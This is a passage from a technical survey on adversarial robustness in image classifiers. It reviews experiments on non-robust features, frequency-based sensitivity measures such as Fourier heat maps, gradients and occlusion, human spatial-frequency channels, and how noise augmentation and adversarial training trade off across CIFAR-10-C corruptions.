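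The two-coefficient images from the first section show how a network can learn the right classes from labels that are all wrong. Suppose an image has label +1, a low-frequency coefficient of 4 and a high-frequency coefficient of 0.2. A perturbation of size 0.4 changes the high-frequency coefficient to −0.2, and the image is relabelled −1. Across the new training set, the sign of the high-frequency coefficient always matches the new label, while the sign of the low-frequency coefficient matches it only 10% of the time. A linear classifier that fits this set perfectly must classify by the sign of the high-frequency coefficient, so it also classifies every unmodified image correctly. A classifier that learned to rely on the low-frequency coefficient from this set would classify only 10% of the unmodified images correctly.

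The outcome would be the same if the two frequencies were swapped, so that the fine detail was strong and the coarse variation faint. Neither the construction nor the definitions behind it depend on frequency.

Ilyas and colleagues tested the deterministic network on images with labels shifted as in training. It scored 16.2%, so it had learned more from the fragile signals than from the visible content that contradicted them. When they rebuilt both training sets by perturbing the images against an adversarially trained network, whose predictions are hard to change within this budget, accuracy on the normal test set fell to 25.2% for the random version and 5.8% for the deterministic one. The networks trained on the original relabelled sets also did well on CIFAR-10.1, a separately collected test set, scoring 55% (random) and 44% (deterministic).

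The 25.2% is well above chance, although perturbations against a robust network should carry few fragile signals. One explanation is leakage from robust features. Suppose a robust feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and a perturbation can shift it by only 0.1. Under random relabelling, the feature is initially unrelated to the label, so even a shift of 0.1 towards the target creates a faint correlation that a network can learn. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this by training a linear classifier on ten provably robust features. The classifier's accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 images was 23.5% after random relabelling, but only 6.8% after deterministic relabelling. Part of the 63.3% may therefore come from robust signals. The 43.7% is much harder to explain this way, because the robust signals in that training set point to the wrong class.

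### The "robust" training set

Ilyas and colleagues also tried the reverse, building a training set from which an ordinary network would learn only robust features. For each training image, they took a second image at random and altered it until the penultimate layer of an adversarially trained network gave nearly the same output for both. They gave the altered image the first image's label. The second image's original content is unrelated to that label, so only the features the robust network uses should predict it. As a control, they built a "non-robust" set in the same way, using a network with standard training.

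| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Under attack, ℓ2 budget 0.25 | Under attack, ℓ2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, "robust" images | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, "non-robust" images | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

The third row shows that changing the images alone can make ordinary training produce a more robust network, so the training procedure cannot be the only cause of non-robustness. But the gain is smaller than it first appeared. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, tested networks trained on such images against a stronger suite of attacks and found accuracies of about 12% in one comparison, with an ℓ∞ budget of 4 brightness steps out of 255. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples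 Are Not Created Equal*, measured 2.0% at 8 steps, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network.

Crawford and colleagues also found a likely reason. They repeated the image-matching procedure using the network trained on the "robust" set, and the resulting images looked like those of the "non-robust" set. The network had evidently learned fragile features again from images meant to lack them. If so, images built from a robust network's features may also contain fragile ones.

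### The exchange in Distill

In August 2019 the online journal Distill published six comments on the work, with replies. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that two commenters, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, each reproduced the relabelling result with their own code, though both were sceptical at first.

Justin Gilmer and Dan Hendrycks saw the result as an instance of a broader principle that models fail under new conditions because they rely on superficial correlations. Their natural example was the ImageNet model that classifies about half of all high-pass images correctly. They also argued that adversarial training merely biases networks towards other superficial statistics, and that researchers should look beyond small perturbations measured in a norm. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom,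 Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied that the high-pass result complements their thesis, because it is another case of models using predictive signals that mean nothing to people. They agreed that the set of perturbations should be wider, and expected a wider set to reveal more non-robust features.

The two findings are consistent, but neither experiment shows that both involve the same signals. The high-pass experiment measured accuracy without testing whether the signals behind it were fragile, and the relabelling experiment did not measure which frequencies the model relied on.

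Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, questioned whether the perturbations were needed. He trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two epochs, relabelled the training images with its predictions, and kept only the 18,768 images it had got wrong. A new network trained on these unperturbed, mislabelled images reached 49.7% on the normal test set. Wallace concluded that wrong labels produced by a trained network leak information about that network, so a second network can partly reconstruct it. Engstrom and colleagues replied that the knowledge passes between different architectures, so it must consist of features rather than particular weights, and that a network that copied useless features would not generalise. For example, Wallace's first network may label a horse on grass "frog" because frogs often appear against green. The second network then learns that green suggests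 frogs, which is often true.

That reply holds up well, but the example also shows that a network's success in learning from mislabelled images is little evidence of the frequency of the cues it learned. A green background is about as low-frequency as a visual cue can be, and a network can learn it from mislabelled images just as it can learn faint texture.

### Perturbations that use no feature

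The relabelling experiment shows that some, but not necessarily all, adversarial perturbations contain predictive signals. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed perturbations that fooled one ResNet-18 while ten others, trained from different random starts, still classified the images correctly. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8 steps, these perturbations fooled a freshly trained network less than 1% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary ones. When Nakkiran repeated the deterministic relabelling with them, accuracy on the normal test set was only 2.5%, because the new network had learned to match the visible content to the shifted labels. Ordinary perturbations gave 23.7%.

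Nakkiran also built a dataset with no fragile predictive feature. Each image is all black or all white apart from slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple classifier can withstand very large perturbations on this task. A ResNet-18 was robust after one epoch, but after it had been trained to fit nearly every training label, including the wrong ones, it failed on almost all test images under an ℓ∞ perturbation of 0.01. The only predictive feature in these images is their overall brightness, which has frequency zero, so the network must have become sensitive to pixel noise that predicts nothing. A network's sensitivity to fine detail therefore does not by itself show that the detail is predictive.

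Engstrom and colleagues accepted the result. Their argument was that fixing "bugs", or flaws of a particular network, would not remove the vulnerability to adversarial examples, because the useful but fragile features would remain. They had never meant to claim that adversarial examples cannot be bugs or that the data are the only cause.

Crawford and colleagues tried to measure how common each kind is. For every network they attacked, they trained four more with the same method and different random starts. They averaged the four networks' outputs separately for the original and perturbed images, then computed the Jensen–Shannon distance between the two averages, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. They divided this by the typical distance between normal images of the two classes. The resulting score is near 1 if the perturbation changes the other networks' outputs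 about as much as a real change of class would, and near 0 if it barely changes them.

They treat low scores as a sign of bugs. For a standard-trained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the share of successful perturbations scoring below 0.1 fell steeply as the ℓ∞ budget grew:

| Budget, in brightness steps out of 255 | Share scoring below 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 64.3% |
| 3 | 39.6% |
| 5 | 14.5% |
| 8 | 0.2% |

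An independent property of the perturbations, how well they survive image transformations, supports the distinction. When Crawford and colleagues randomly cropped, rotated or recoloured the perturbed images, the attacked network still predicted the target class 95% of the time for ordinary perturbations, but returned to the original class 86% of the time for perturbations built by Nakkiran's method. Retraining on Nakkiran's perturbations gave accuracies of 11.3% with random labels and 7.8% with deterministic ones, compared with 62.0% and 33.4% for ordinary perturbations.

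The two weaknesses also respond differently to training. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for network weights whose close neighbours also give a low loss, reduced the share of low scores at a budget of 1 step from 64.3% to 27.8%, but the average ℓ2 perturbation needed to alter the predictive features stayed at 0.38. Adversarial training raised that average to 1.61.

The score is itself biased because it counts a feature as real only if other networks trained in the same way also use it. A predictive signal that only one network learned would look like a bug. Crawford and colleagues expect a continuum rather than two distinct groups. Even so, the table gives reason for caution in inferring the frequency of predictive features from the spectrum of attacks, because at a small budget the average spectrum may mostly reflect bugs.

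The outcome of relabelling also depends on the thickness of the attacked network's boundary, which is the width of the zone between classes where its confidence changes gradually. *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models* (2020) uses the accuracy after retraining as a "non-robust feature score" and finds that the score falls when the attacked network has a thicker boundary. The paper suggests that perturbations against such a network are closer to random, but leaves this explanation for future work to test. A low score therefore need not mean that the data contain few fragile features.

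### Fragile parts of robust patterns

If fragile signals are predictive, they might be artefacts of a dataset or small parts of the objects people recognise. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, argue that many are small parts of objects, which they call entangled features. For instance, the texture of a dog's nose is easy to disturb but belongs to the larger and more robust pattern of a dog.

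One experiment trained networks on relabelled adversarial images, where only fragile features should help, and tested them on images built from a robust network, where only robust features should help. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, accuracy should be at chance or below. On CIFAR-10, networks trained with random relabelling scored 21% to 23%. Those trained with deterministic relabelling, which guards against leakage, scored 11% to 14%, barely above chance, which is 10%. Networks trained with deterministic relabelling did better on a nine-class version of ImageNet, scoring 22% to 24%, where chance is about 11%.

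These results support some entanglement, but the CIFAR-10 effect is small after controlling for leakage. The test also assumes that images built from a robust network contain no separate fragile features, and later work by Crawford and colleagues casts doubt on that assumption. Entanglement is still plausible in frequency terms. Outlines survive both low-pass and high-pass filters, so a fragile high-frequency signal could be predictive because it belongs to a shape that people see clearly.

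### Training without labels

Li and colleagues object that a feature may help with one training task without capturing anything general about images. They took "robust" and "non-robust" image sets, built by the matching procedure described above, and trained networks on them without labels by matching altered copies of the same image, filling in hidden patches, or removing noise. They then trained a linear classifier on each network's output and compared its accuracy with the same method's accuracy on natural images. In the worst case across these three methods and ordinary supervised training, accuracy with the non-robust CIFAR-10 images was 0.307 times that with natural images, compared with 0.791 times for the robust ones. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one kind of training rather than "real" features.

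This changes the meaning of "useful", since by the usual definition a signal can be predictive even if a network learns it only through supervised training. The low figure is also less surprising because each image in the non-robust set still shows the unrelated picture it started from, and training without labels does little to make a network learn anything else about it. In the two-coefficient example, the high-frequency coefficient has 1/400 of the energy of the low-frequency one, so a network that learns by reconstructing images could ignore it with almost no increase in error. The result is therefore only weak evidence that the fragile features are not predictive, though it is good evidence that they are faint and specific to a task.

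### The missing link to frequency

Connecting the relabelling result to high frequencies requires showing which frequencies carry the signal that the second network learns. Several studies come close to showing this. In *Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2020) used the matching procedure to build robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 test images, then examined their spectra. The robust versions differed from natural images mostly at low frequencies, and the non-robust versions mostly at middle frequencies, not the highest. However, the paper is inconsistent about the comparison image, describing it in one place as the original and in another as the image the procedure started from. Only a comparison with the starting image would isolate what the procedure changed. Spectra also show how large a change is at each frequency, but not which part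 of the change a network can learn from.

*Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness* (2021) reports that adversarial examples made against an ordinary network reduced the accuracy of networks trained on high-pass images to about 10% on CIFAR-10, 20% on SVHN and 50% on a small version of ImageNet. This suggests that ordinary networks share some fragile high-frequency features with networks that can use only high frequencies, especially on CIFAR-10. The experiment does not show how much of the relabelling result those features could explain.

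*A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) splits adversarial perturbations into frequency bands and adds each band to test images. The most damaging band depends on the dataset, and on Tiny ImageNet it is the low frequencies. This experiment shows which part of a perturbation fools an existing network, but not whether a new network can learn anything from that part. Nakkiran's perturbations, for example, fool an existing network, but a new network trained on them learns nothing from them.

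The decisive test would combine this splitting with retraining. An experimenter would take the deterministic set, split each perturbation at a stated frequency cutoff, and add only the low or only the high part back to the original image. They would keep the target label and train a new network on each version. Splitting the perturbation is better than filtering the whole image, because a high-pass filter would make the task easier by also removing much of the visible content that points to the wrong class.

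If the predictive, fragile signal is mostly high-frequency, the network trained with the high-frequency part of the perturbation should keep most of the 43.7% accuracy, while the one trained with the low-frequency part should classify real dogs as frogs. If both networks do well, the signal is not confined to high frequencies. The two parts would need equal ℓ2 norms, or the comparison would favour whichever band contained more of the perturbation. The test would also need several cutoffs and a dataset of larger images, because CIFAR-10 alone could not show whether the result depends on frequency in cycles per image or on closeness to the highest frequency the pixel grid can represent.

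## Measuring a trained model's sensitivity frequency by frequency

Retraining experiments show what a network can learn from a frequency band. To find out which frequencies a trained network responds to, researchers keep its weights fixed, change one frequency of the input at a time and record how the output changes. They can add a wave at that frequency, compute the effect of an infinitesimal change, or remove the frequency. These methods can rank the frequencies of the same network differently.

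### Fourier heat maps

The most widely used of these tools is the Fourier heat map of Yin and colleagues. For each frequency (i, j), they build a real-valued wave U with an ℓ2 norm of 1, whose Fourier transform is zero except at (i, j) and at the mirrored frequency (−i, −j), which every real wave needs. They then replace each test image X with

X + r · v · U

where v is a fixed norm and r is +1 or −1 at random. The error rate on these images gives the colour of one point in the map, and repeating the test for every frequency fills in the rest. One colour channel of a CIFAR-10 image has 514 distinct waves, almost all of which appear at two mirrored points.

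Tsuzuku and Sato (2018), in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*, made similar maps for six datasets and several architectures. They capped each wave's peak at 10 brightness steps out of 255 on CIFAR-10 and 20 on ImageNet, and measured the share of predictions that changed. Most convolutional networks had regions of the spectrum where a single wave changed a large share of predictions. On CIFAR-10 and the similar CIFAR-100, some waves changed 90% or more.

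To check whether the model is especially sensitive to waves, they compared waves with two other kinds of disturbance. One, changing a single pixel as far as possible, altered almost no predictions on any dataset. This comparison is reasonable on CIFAR-10, where the wave has an ℓ2 norm of about 1.5 and a one-pixel change can reach 1.7, but not on ImageNet, where the wave's norm is about 21 and the one-pixel limit is still 1.7.

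Random noise with the same peak limit is a better control. It changed 8.1% of a Wide ResNet's predictions on CIFAR-10, while the most effective single frequency changed 82.3%. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with a limit of 10 steps, the figures were 8.5% and 38.7%. The comparison favors the single frequency because Tsuzuku and Sato picked the best of many frequencies but did not search for the best noise pattern. Selection alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

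Tsuzuku and Sato's ImageNet networks were most sensitive to middle frequencies and fairly robust to the highest ones. A multilayer perceptron, which has no convolutional filters, showed no comparable sensitivity to particular frequencies on most datasets. They had predicted such a difference from the mathematics of convolution. They also explained that the sensitive frequencies form patches because a filter three pixels wide is too small to tell neighbouring frequencies apart. When they trained such filters to respond strongly to one wave, the filters responded to similar waves too.

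Yin and colleagues found that, at a norm of 4, a CIFAR-10 network with standard training was highly sensitive to every frequency except the lowest. Adversarial training and training with Gaussian noise both made the network much more robust at higher frequencies and somewhat less robust at the lowest. They found the same pattern on ImageNet, at a norm of 15.7, for standard and noise-augmented networks, but did not show results for an adversarially trained one.

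The ImageNet map at norm 15.7 covers only the central 63 by 63 frequencies, or waves of up to 31 cycles along each axis, while the images can hold up to 112. Its edge is therefore in the lower third of the range, so the map doesn't necessarily contradict Tsuzuku and Sato's finding that high frequencies matter little on ImageNet. Yin and colleagues also made a full map at norm 40, where error reached at least 95% over a large area around the centre. This is consistent with a network that is most sensitive to low to middle frequencies.

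Readers can also misread a map's layout, because Yin and colleagues put the lowest frequency at the centre, whereas Tsuzuku and Sato put the highest there. The same confusion can cause bugs in code. An appendix to *Cross-Modal Attention Acts as a Frequency Filter* (2026) reports that the paper's code built a mask in one layout and applied it to data in the other, so its "low-band" noise was high-frequency noise and vice versa. The mistake did not affect the analyses, because they used the measured spectrum of each disturbance rather than its name.

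Yin and colleagues checked their maps with noise spread over a band of frequencies. They filtered random noise, rescaled it to a norm of 8 in each colour channel and added it to CIFAR-10 images. When the noise contained only the constant component and waves of at most one cycle along each axis, the standard-trained network made less than half as many errors as the noise-augmented and adversarially trained networks. With high-frequency noise, those two networks did far better than the standard one. Because the norm is fixed, widening the band spreads the noise from a few strong waves to hundreds of weak ones, so the results are easiest to interpret by comparing networks at the same bandwidth.

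### How large the test waves are

The table converts the norms to root-mean-square pixel changes, in brightness steps out of 255, which are easier to judge. The conversion depends on whether the norm applies to each colour channel or to all three together. Yin and colleagues write that they "perturb every channel independently", which suggests that each channel receives a wave of the full norm, and they say so explicitly for the band-limited noise. If the norm in the heat maps instead covers all three channels together, the changes are smaller by a factor of √3.

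| Test by Yin and colleagues | ℓ2 norm | Change if the norm applies to each channel | Change if three channels share the norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 heat map | 4 | 32 | 18 |
| CIFAR-10 band-limited noise | 8 | 64 | does not apply |
| ImageNet heat map | 15.7 | 18 | 10 |
| ImageNet heat map, full spectrum | 40 | 46 | 26 |

An adversarial perturbation within the common ℓ∞ budget of 8 steps has a root-mean-square change of at most 8. All of these tests exceed that limit, the CIFAR-10 heat map by a factor of 2.3 or 4. The peaks of a wave are higher still, at about 1.4 times its root-mean-square value. Tsuzuku and Sato's CIFAR-10 waves are much closer to the usual budget, with a peak of 10 and a root-mean-square change of about 7. A high error rate in Yin's maps therefore shows weakness against plainly visible patterns, but it does not show that a frequency is non-robust within an ordinary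 adversarial budget.

A test wave of fixed norm is also stronger relative to the image's own waves at high frequencies, because natural images have much weaker waves there. For example, if the pixel values of a 32-by-32 channel have a standard deviation of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and its power follows the 1/f² law exactly, then its wave at one cycle per image has a norm of about 2 and its wave at 15 cycles has a norm of about 0.13. A test wave of norm 4 is twice as strong as the first and 30 times as strong as the second. It is still weaker than the channel's low-frequency waves of up to 4 cycles combined, which have a norm of about 5.

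A classifier can be sensitive to an added wave without relying on the wave already in the image. In the two-coefficient images of the first section, the low-frequency coefficient has size 4 and the high-frequency one has size 0.2. Suppose a classifier adds them and answers with the sign of the sum. A disturbance of size 5 with a random sign flips its answer half the time, whichever coefficient it hits, so a heat map would show equal sensitivity to both. Yet deleting the high-frequency coefficient would not change any of its answers.

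For a linear score Σ wₖXₖ, where Xₖ is the image's coefficient at frequency k and wₖ is its weight, adding a wave of size v at frequency k changes the score by v·wₖ, while deleting that frequency changes it by wₖXₖ. In photographs, the magnitude of Xₖ falls roughly as 1/f, so a network with equal weights at all frequencies would look equally sensitive to every frequency in a heat map but would depend mostly on low frequencies in a deletion test. Real networks are not linear, but this difference in amplitude still affects both kinds of test.

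### Measuring sensitivity with gradients

A gradient measures how fast the loss changes when the input changes very slightly, so it doesn't require choosing a norm. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* shows that the Fourier transform of the ordinary pixel gradient equals the gradient with respect to the image's Fourier coefficients. This holds because the transform, with suitable scaling, preserves lengths and angles. One gradient computation per image therefore gives the sensitivity to every frequency. The paper's measure is the sum of the transformed gradient's squared coefficients around each ring of equal frequency, divided by the total over all rings except frequency zero.

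The sensitivity of standard-trained networks, averaged over 1,000 validation images, peaked at high frequencies on CIFAR-10, middle frequencies on ImageNet and low frequencies on SVHN. Adversarially trained networks were most sensitive to low frequencies on all three datasets. Gaussian noise augmentation shifted sensitivity only slightly towards low frequencies. Training on stylised ImageNet pictures, which discourages networks from using texture, also shifted sensitivity towards low frequencies.

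The paper checked the measure by adding single-frequency waves to images. The standard-trained CIFAR-10 network made most errors at middle to high frequencies, and the SVHN network at low to middle ones. This broadly matches the pattern in their gradients, even though gradients measure the effect of infinitesimal changes and the waves were large.

Higher-frequency rings contain more coefficients, and on CIFAR-10 the ring at 16 cycles has about eight times as many as the ring at 2. A network equally sensitive to every coefficient would therefore appear more sensitive to high frequencies. This effect may account for part of the high-frequency peak in the CIFAR-10 curve, but the ImageNet curve peaks at middle frequencies despite it.

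Each curve also shows only the share of total sensitivity at each frequency, so a robust network can have a larger share at low frequencies than a standard-trained one and still be less sensitive to them in absolute terms. The paper averages the gradient over the three colour channels before taking its Fourier transform, so opposite effects of two colours cancel out.

### Deleting frequencies

Wang, Yang and colleagues avoided gradients because earlier work had found that gradient-based explanations can change completely after a tiny change to the image. Their occlusion score deletes one frequency and records how far the score for a chosen class falls:

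O(i) = f(x) − f(x without frequency i)

Here f is the network's score for the class before the scores become probabilities. The test uses the cosine transform and deletes all components with the same frequency together. The experiments used CIFAR-10, with one standard-trained ResNet-50 and three adversarially trained ones.

The lowest frequency had the highest score in every network. The standard-trained network also had substantial scores at middle and high frequencies, while the adversarially trained networks' scores were mostly confined to low frequencies. Wang, Yang and colleagues concluded that reliance on high-frequency features causes the vulnerability, and that adversarial training works by shifting reliance towards low frequencies.

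The evidence for the shift on CIFAR-10 is good, since heat maps, gradients and deletion all show it. The causal conclusion is weaker, because adversarial training changes many things about a network besides its frequency profile. Deleting frequencies one at a time also underestimates information that several of them share, as the search for frequency shortcuts showed.

Maiya and colleagues object that the conclusion does not extend to larger images. They computed the cosine transform of the gradient of the network's highest class score with respect to the adversarial perturbation. On CIFAR-10, the strongest values were at high frequencies after standard training and at lower frequencies after adversarial training. On TinyImageNet and ImageNet, they were already at low to middle frequencies after standard training, and adversarial training concentrated them further. Adversarial training therefore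 did not shift sensitivity from high to low frequencies on every dataset.

The objection holds for frequencies measured relative to the pixel grid. The contrast looks different in cycles per image, because the finest detail in a CIFAR-10 image falls in the low part of the ImageNet spectrum. Maiya and colleagues report similar behaviour at different image sizes, which suggests that resolution is not the whole explanation.

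### Learning which frequencies a network needs

Karantzas, Besier and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding robustness and generalization of artificial neural networks through Fourier masks*, used an optimiser to select frequencies together instead of deleting them one by one. They froze a trained network and multiplied each Fourier coefficient of its input by an adjustable number. They then adjusted these numbers, which form a mask, to minimise the sum of their absolute values while keeping the network's loss close to its original value. The frequencies that remain in the mask are the ones the network needs to perform as before.

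They tried this on a small scale, with VGG11, an older convolutional network, and greyscale images from five ImageNet classes. A single mask for the whole validation set had more weight at low frequencies after adversarial training than after standard training, but the shift was much stronger in some directions than in others. The ring-by-ring gradient measure would hide this difference because it averages over all directions. Training on randomly rescaled images also moved the mask towards low frequencies, while training on rotated images moved it towards high ones.

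Masks for single images were very sparse. People saw only unrecognisable textures in the filtered images, yet the standard-trained network classified them as accurately as the originals. When Karantzas and colleagues kept only the frequencies that the mask had removed, people could still recognise the images, but the network's accuracy fell by about 45%. Applying an original image's mask to an adversarially perturbed version of that image also restored the correct classification.

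These single-image results are weaker than they look, because the optimiser uses the correct label and adjusts a separate number for every frequency. It can find a mask that pushes the network towards that label even if the network normally relies on much more of the spectrum. That would also explain why the masks restored correct answers on perturbed images. Karantzas and colleagues found that a linear classifier could tell an image's class from its mask alone, and took this as a sign that each class has its own essential frequencies, but it could equally mean that the masks contain information about the label used to make them. The masks for the whole validation set are less prone to this problem because a single mask must work for nearly 2,000 images from all five classes.

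### The frequency band people use

People may not use the same frequencies as networks. Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, tested both with a method from hearing research called critical band masking. They showed 14 people and 76 networks greyscale ImageNet pictures from 16 everyday categories, with added noise one octave wide and centred on one of seven frequencies from 1.75 to 112 cycles per image. They measured how much noise at each frequency reduced accuracy to 50%, then fitted a bell-shaped curve to the results. The width of this curve at half its height is the bandwidth of the person's or network's "channel".

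The human channel peaked at roughly 28 to 56 cycles per image. It was 1.00 octave wide, about the same as earlier studies found for letters and striped patterns. The network channels ranged from 2.30 octaves for ViT-B, a vision transformer, to 5.98 for an adversarially trained ResNet-50. The networks therefore failed under both lower- and higher-frequency noise that barely affected people's performance.

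The noise in this test matches photographs better than the waves in a heat map do. Photographs have roughly equal energy in every octave, so one-octave noise of fixed total power is about equally strong relative to the image in every band. This may help explain why Subramanian and colleagues describe the network channels as centred on low frequencies, even though heat maps of standard-trained networks show few errors at the lowest frequencies.

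The human channel is the band of frequencies where noise most impairs recognition, but people can also use frequencies outside it. For example, CIFAR-10 images contain nothing above 16 cycles along either axis, which is below the human peak, yet people can still recognise many of them. Subramanian and colleagues note that in people, too, removing frequencies gives different results from adding noise to them.

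They suggest that networks with narrower channels might be more robust, but in their own data on adversarially trained networks, stronger training both improved accuracy under attack and widened the channel. Bandwidth, centre frequency and peak sensitivity to noise together accounted for 66% of the differences in robustness among these networks. Low contrast may have contributed to the widening, because the test reduces every image to 20% of its normal contrast to leave room for the noise, and adversarially trained networks perform poorly at low contrast. The width of 5.98 octaves is also close to the full range of frequencies tested, so it is imprecise.

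Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, tested the human band more directly. They studied seven convolutional networks trained to match brain activity in different human visual areas, and four controls. They estimated each network's reliance on an octave from the share of adversarial perturbation power that fell in it. Networks with a larger share at 28 to 56 cycles tended to be more robust (rank correlation 0.98), as did those with a larger share below 3.5 cycles (0.87). Networks with larger shares at 7 to 14 cycles (−0.67) or 56 to 112 cycles (−0.81) tended to be less robust. This pattern does not fit a simple division into robust low frequencies and fragile high ones.

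Training experiments did not support the correlations as an explanation for robustness. When Shao and colleagues trained networks to favour the human band, robustness did not improve and sometimes fell. Training networks to favour low frequencies improved robustness only modestly, even though it changed the frequency profile much more than training on brain activity had.

### Transformers and recent models

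Most of these measurements come from convolutional networks. *Towards Building More Robust Models with Frequency Bias* (2023) summarises research that found that transformer blocks smooth out fast variation in a network's internal features, while convolutional networks amplify it. Despite this smoothing, direct measurements do not support the idea that transformers are insensitive to fine detail in images.

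*Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* used its gradient measure and found that a vision transformer trained on ImageNet was sensitive to middle and high frequencies. Sensitivity tapered off at high frequencies in several convolutional networks, and another, InceptionV3, was more sensitive to low frequencies. *Improving Vision Transformers by Revisiting High-frequency Components* (2022) made a heat map of ViT-B with Yin's ImageNet norm of 15.7 and found it highly sensitive to what the paper calls high-frequency noise. That map also stops at 31 cycles, so it shows weakness at frequencies that are low to middle for an ImageNet crop and does not test the highest ones.

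A network can smooth its internal features and still be sensitive to fine detail in the image. A transformer with 16-pixel patches turns a 224-pixel image into a 14-by-14 grid, on which features cannot vary faster than 7 cycles per image. Finer image detail affects the numbers that describe each patch before they enter the transformer blocks. Smoothing these numbers across the grid removes differences between neighbouring patches but need not remove information about texture within a patch.

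Transformers also differ greatly from one another. *HAFI-VLM* (2026) tracked the frequency content of internal features layer by layer in three transformers: CLIP, trained to match images with text; DINOv2, trained on images without labels; and one trained on labelled images. Each model's profile was nearly the same across six benchmarks, but the profiles differed markedly between models. The paper attributes the profiles mainly to architecture and training rather than to the images. *Beyond Compression* (2026) measured how well a linear model could recover each frequency band from the features of CLIP and DINOv2. DINOv2's final step, which condenses the image into a summary, made every band harder to recover, especially low to middle frequencies, while CLIP's final projection had almost no effect. Neither study shows which of this information affects the model's answers.

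*Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics* (2025) tested whether large pretrained models can detect faint patterns. None matched human sensitivity across frequencies. DINOv2 was most sensitive at middle frequencies, as people broadly are, but many models were less sensitive at low ones, perhaps because they had learned to ignore changes in lighting. Better classifiers may still be closer to human vision in some respects. *The Role of Frequency in Shaping Features from Artificial Vision Models* (2024) found that higher-performing models depended more on low frequencies and on phase, which records where each wave's peaks fall, but remained well behind people.

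Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, extended this kind of test to models that answer questions about images. They gave models such as Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-1.5 images of noise confined to one frequency band, asked whether each image contained a pattern, and found the contrast at which the model answered yes half the time. Model size had no consistent effect on how closely the results matched human sensitivity. The correlation with the human sensitivity curve was 0.86 for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL and 0.31 for the 7-billion-parameter version.

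They then checked whether sensitivity to these artificial patterns predicts errors on photographs. For two versions of another model, InternVL3, they disturbed pictures from ten ImageNet classes one frequency band at a time, either adding noise or removing some of the image's content, and kept the average pixel error equal across bands. In both versions and with both methods, accuracy fell most at the frequencies where the model detected faint patterns best, and adding noise did more damage than removing content. The noise is random, although Hernández-Cámara and colleagues call it adversarial, so the result does not give the model's worst-case accuracy. The sensitivity curves also changed with the wording of the question, particularly for the InternVL2.5 models, so the test partly measures how the model interprets a word such as "pattern".

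## How augmentation and adversarial training trade one corruption for another

The benchmarks CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C measure how well a network performs under ordinary damage such as sensor noise or fog. Heat maps do not show this directly, because photographs rarely contain a single added wave. On these benchmarks, training methods that protect a network from noise often make it worse in fog and at low contrast. Yin and colleagues proposed that spatial frequency explains this trade-off.

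### The benchmarks and their score

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applied 15 types of corruption to the ImageNet validation images, each at five severities. Three are noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse), four are blur (defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom), four come from weather or daylight (snow, frost, fog and brightness), and four are digital (contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression). They made CIFAR-10-C in the same way. They discourage training on these corruptions because the benchmarks should measure how a network handles corruptions it wasn't trained on.

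Some corruptions are much harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's errors by those of AlexNet, an early convolutional network. For model f and corruption c, the corruption error is

CE(f, c) = [E(f, c, 1) + … + E(f, c, 5)] / [E(AlexNet, c, 1) + … + E(AlexNet, c, 5)]

where E(f, c, s) is the error rate at severity s. The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of CE over the 15 types, usually written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better. A ResNet-50 scored 76.7, but it also makes far fewer errors on clean images (23.9%, compared with AlexNet's 43.5%). When Hendrycks and Dietterich subtracted each network's clean error before dividing, the ResNet's advantage disappeared.

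### Gains on noise, losses in fog

Yin and colleagues compared four networks on CIFAR-10-C. The first had standard training. The second was trained on images with added Gaussian noise, whose standard deviation varied between 0 and 0.1 for pixel values from 0 to 1. The third had adversarial training. The fourth was trained with AutoAugment, a mixture of image transformations that an automated search had selected for clean accuracy, but without its brightness and contrast transformations, which overlap with the benchmark. The table gives accuracies averaged over the five severities, with the mCE in the last row.

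| Test images | Standard | Gaussian noise | Adversarial | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96% | 94% | 87% | 97% |
| Average over all corruptions | 77% | 83% | 81% | 86% |
| Shot noise | 68% | 92% | 83% | 78% |
| Gaussian blur | 73% | 79% | 82% | 88% |
| Brightness | 95% | 92% | 87% | 96% |
| Contrast | 82% | 57% | 77% | 95% |
| Fog | 90% | 72% | 73% | 95% |
| mCE (standard network = 100) | 100 | 98 | 108 | 64 |

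Training on noise gains about 25 points on shot noise, but loses 25 on contrast and 18 on fog.

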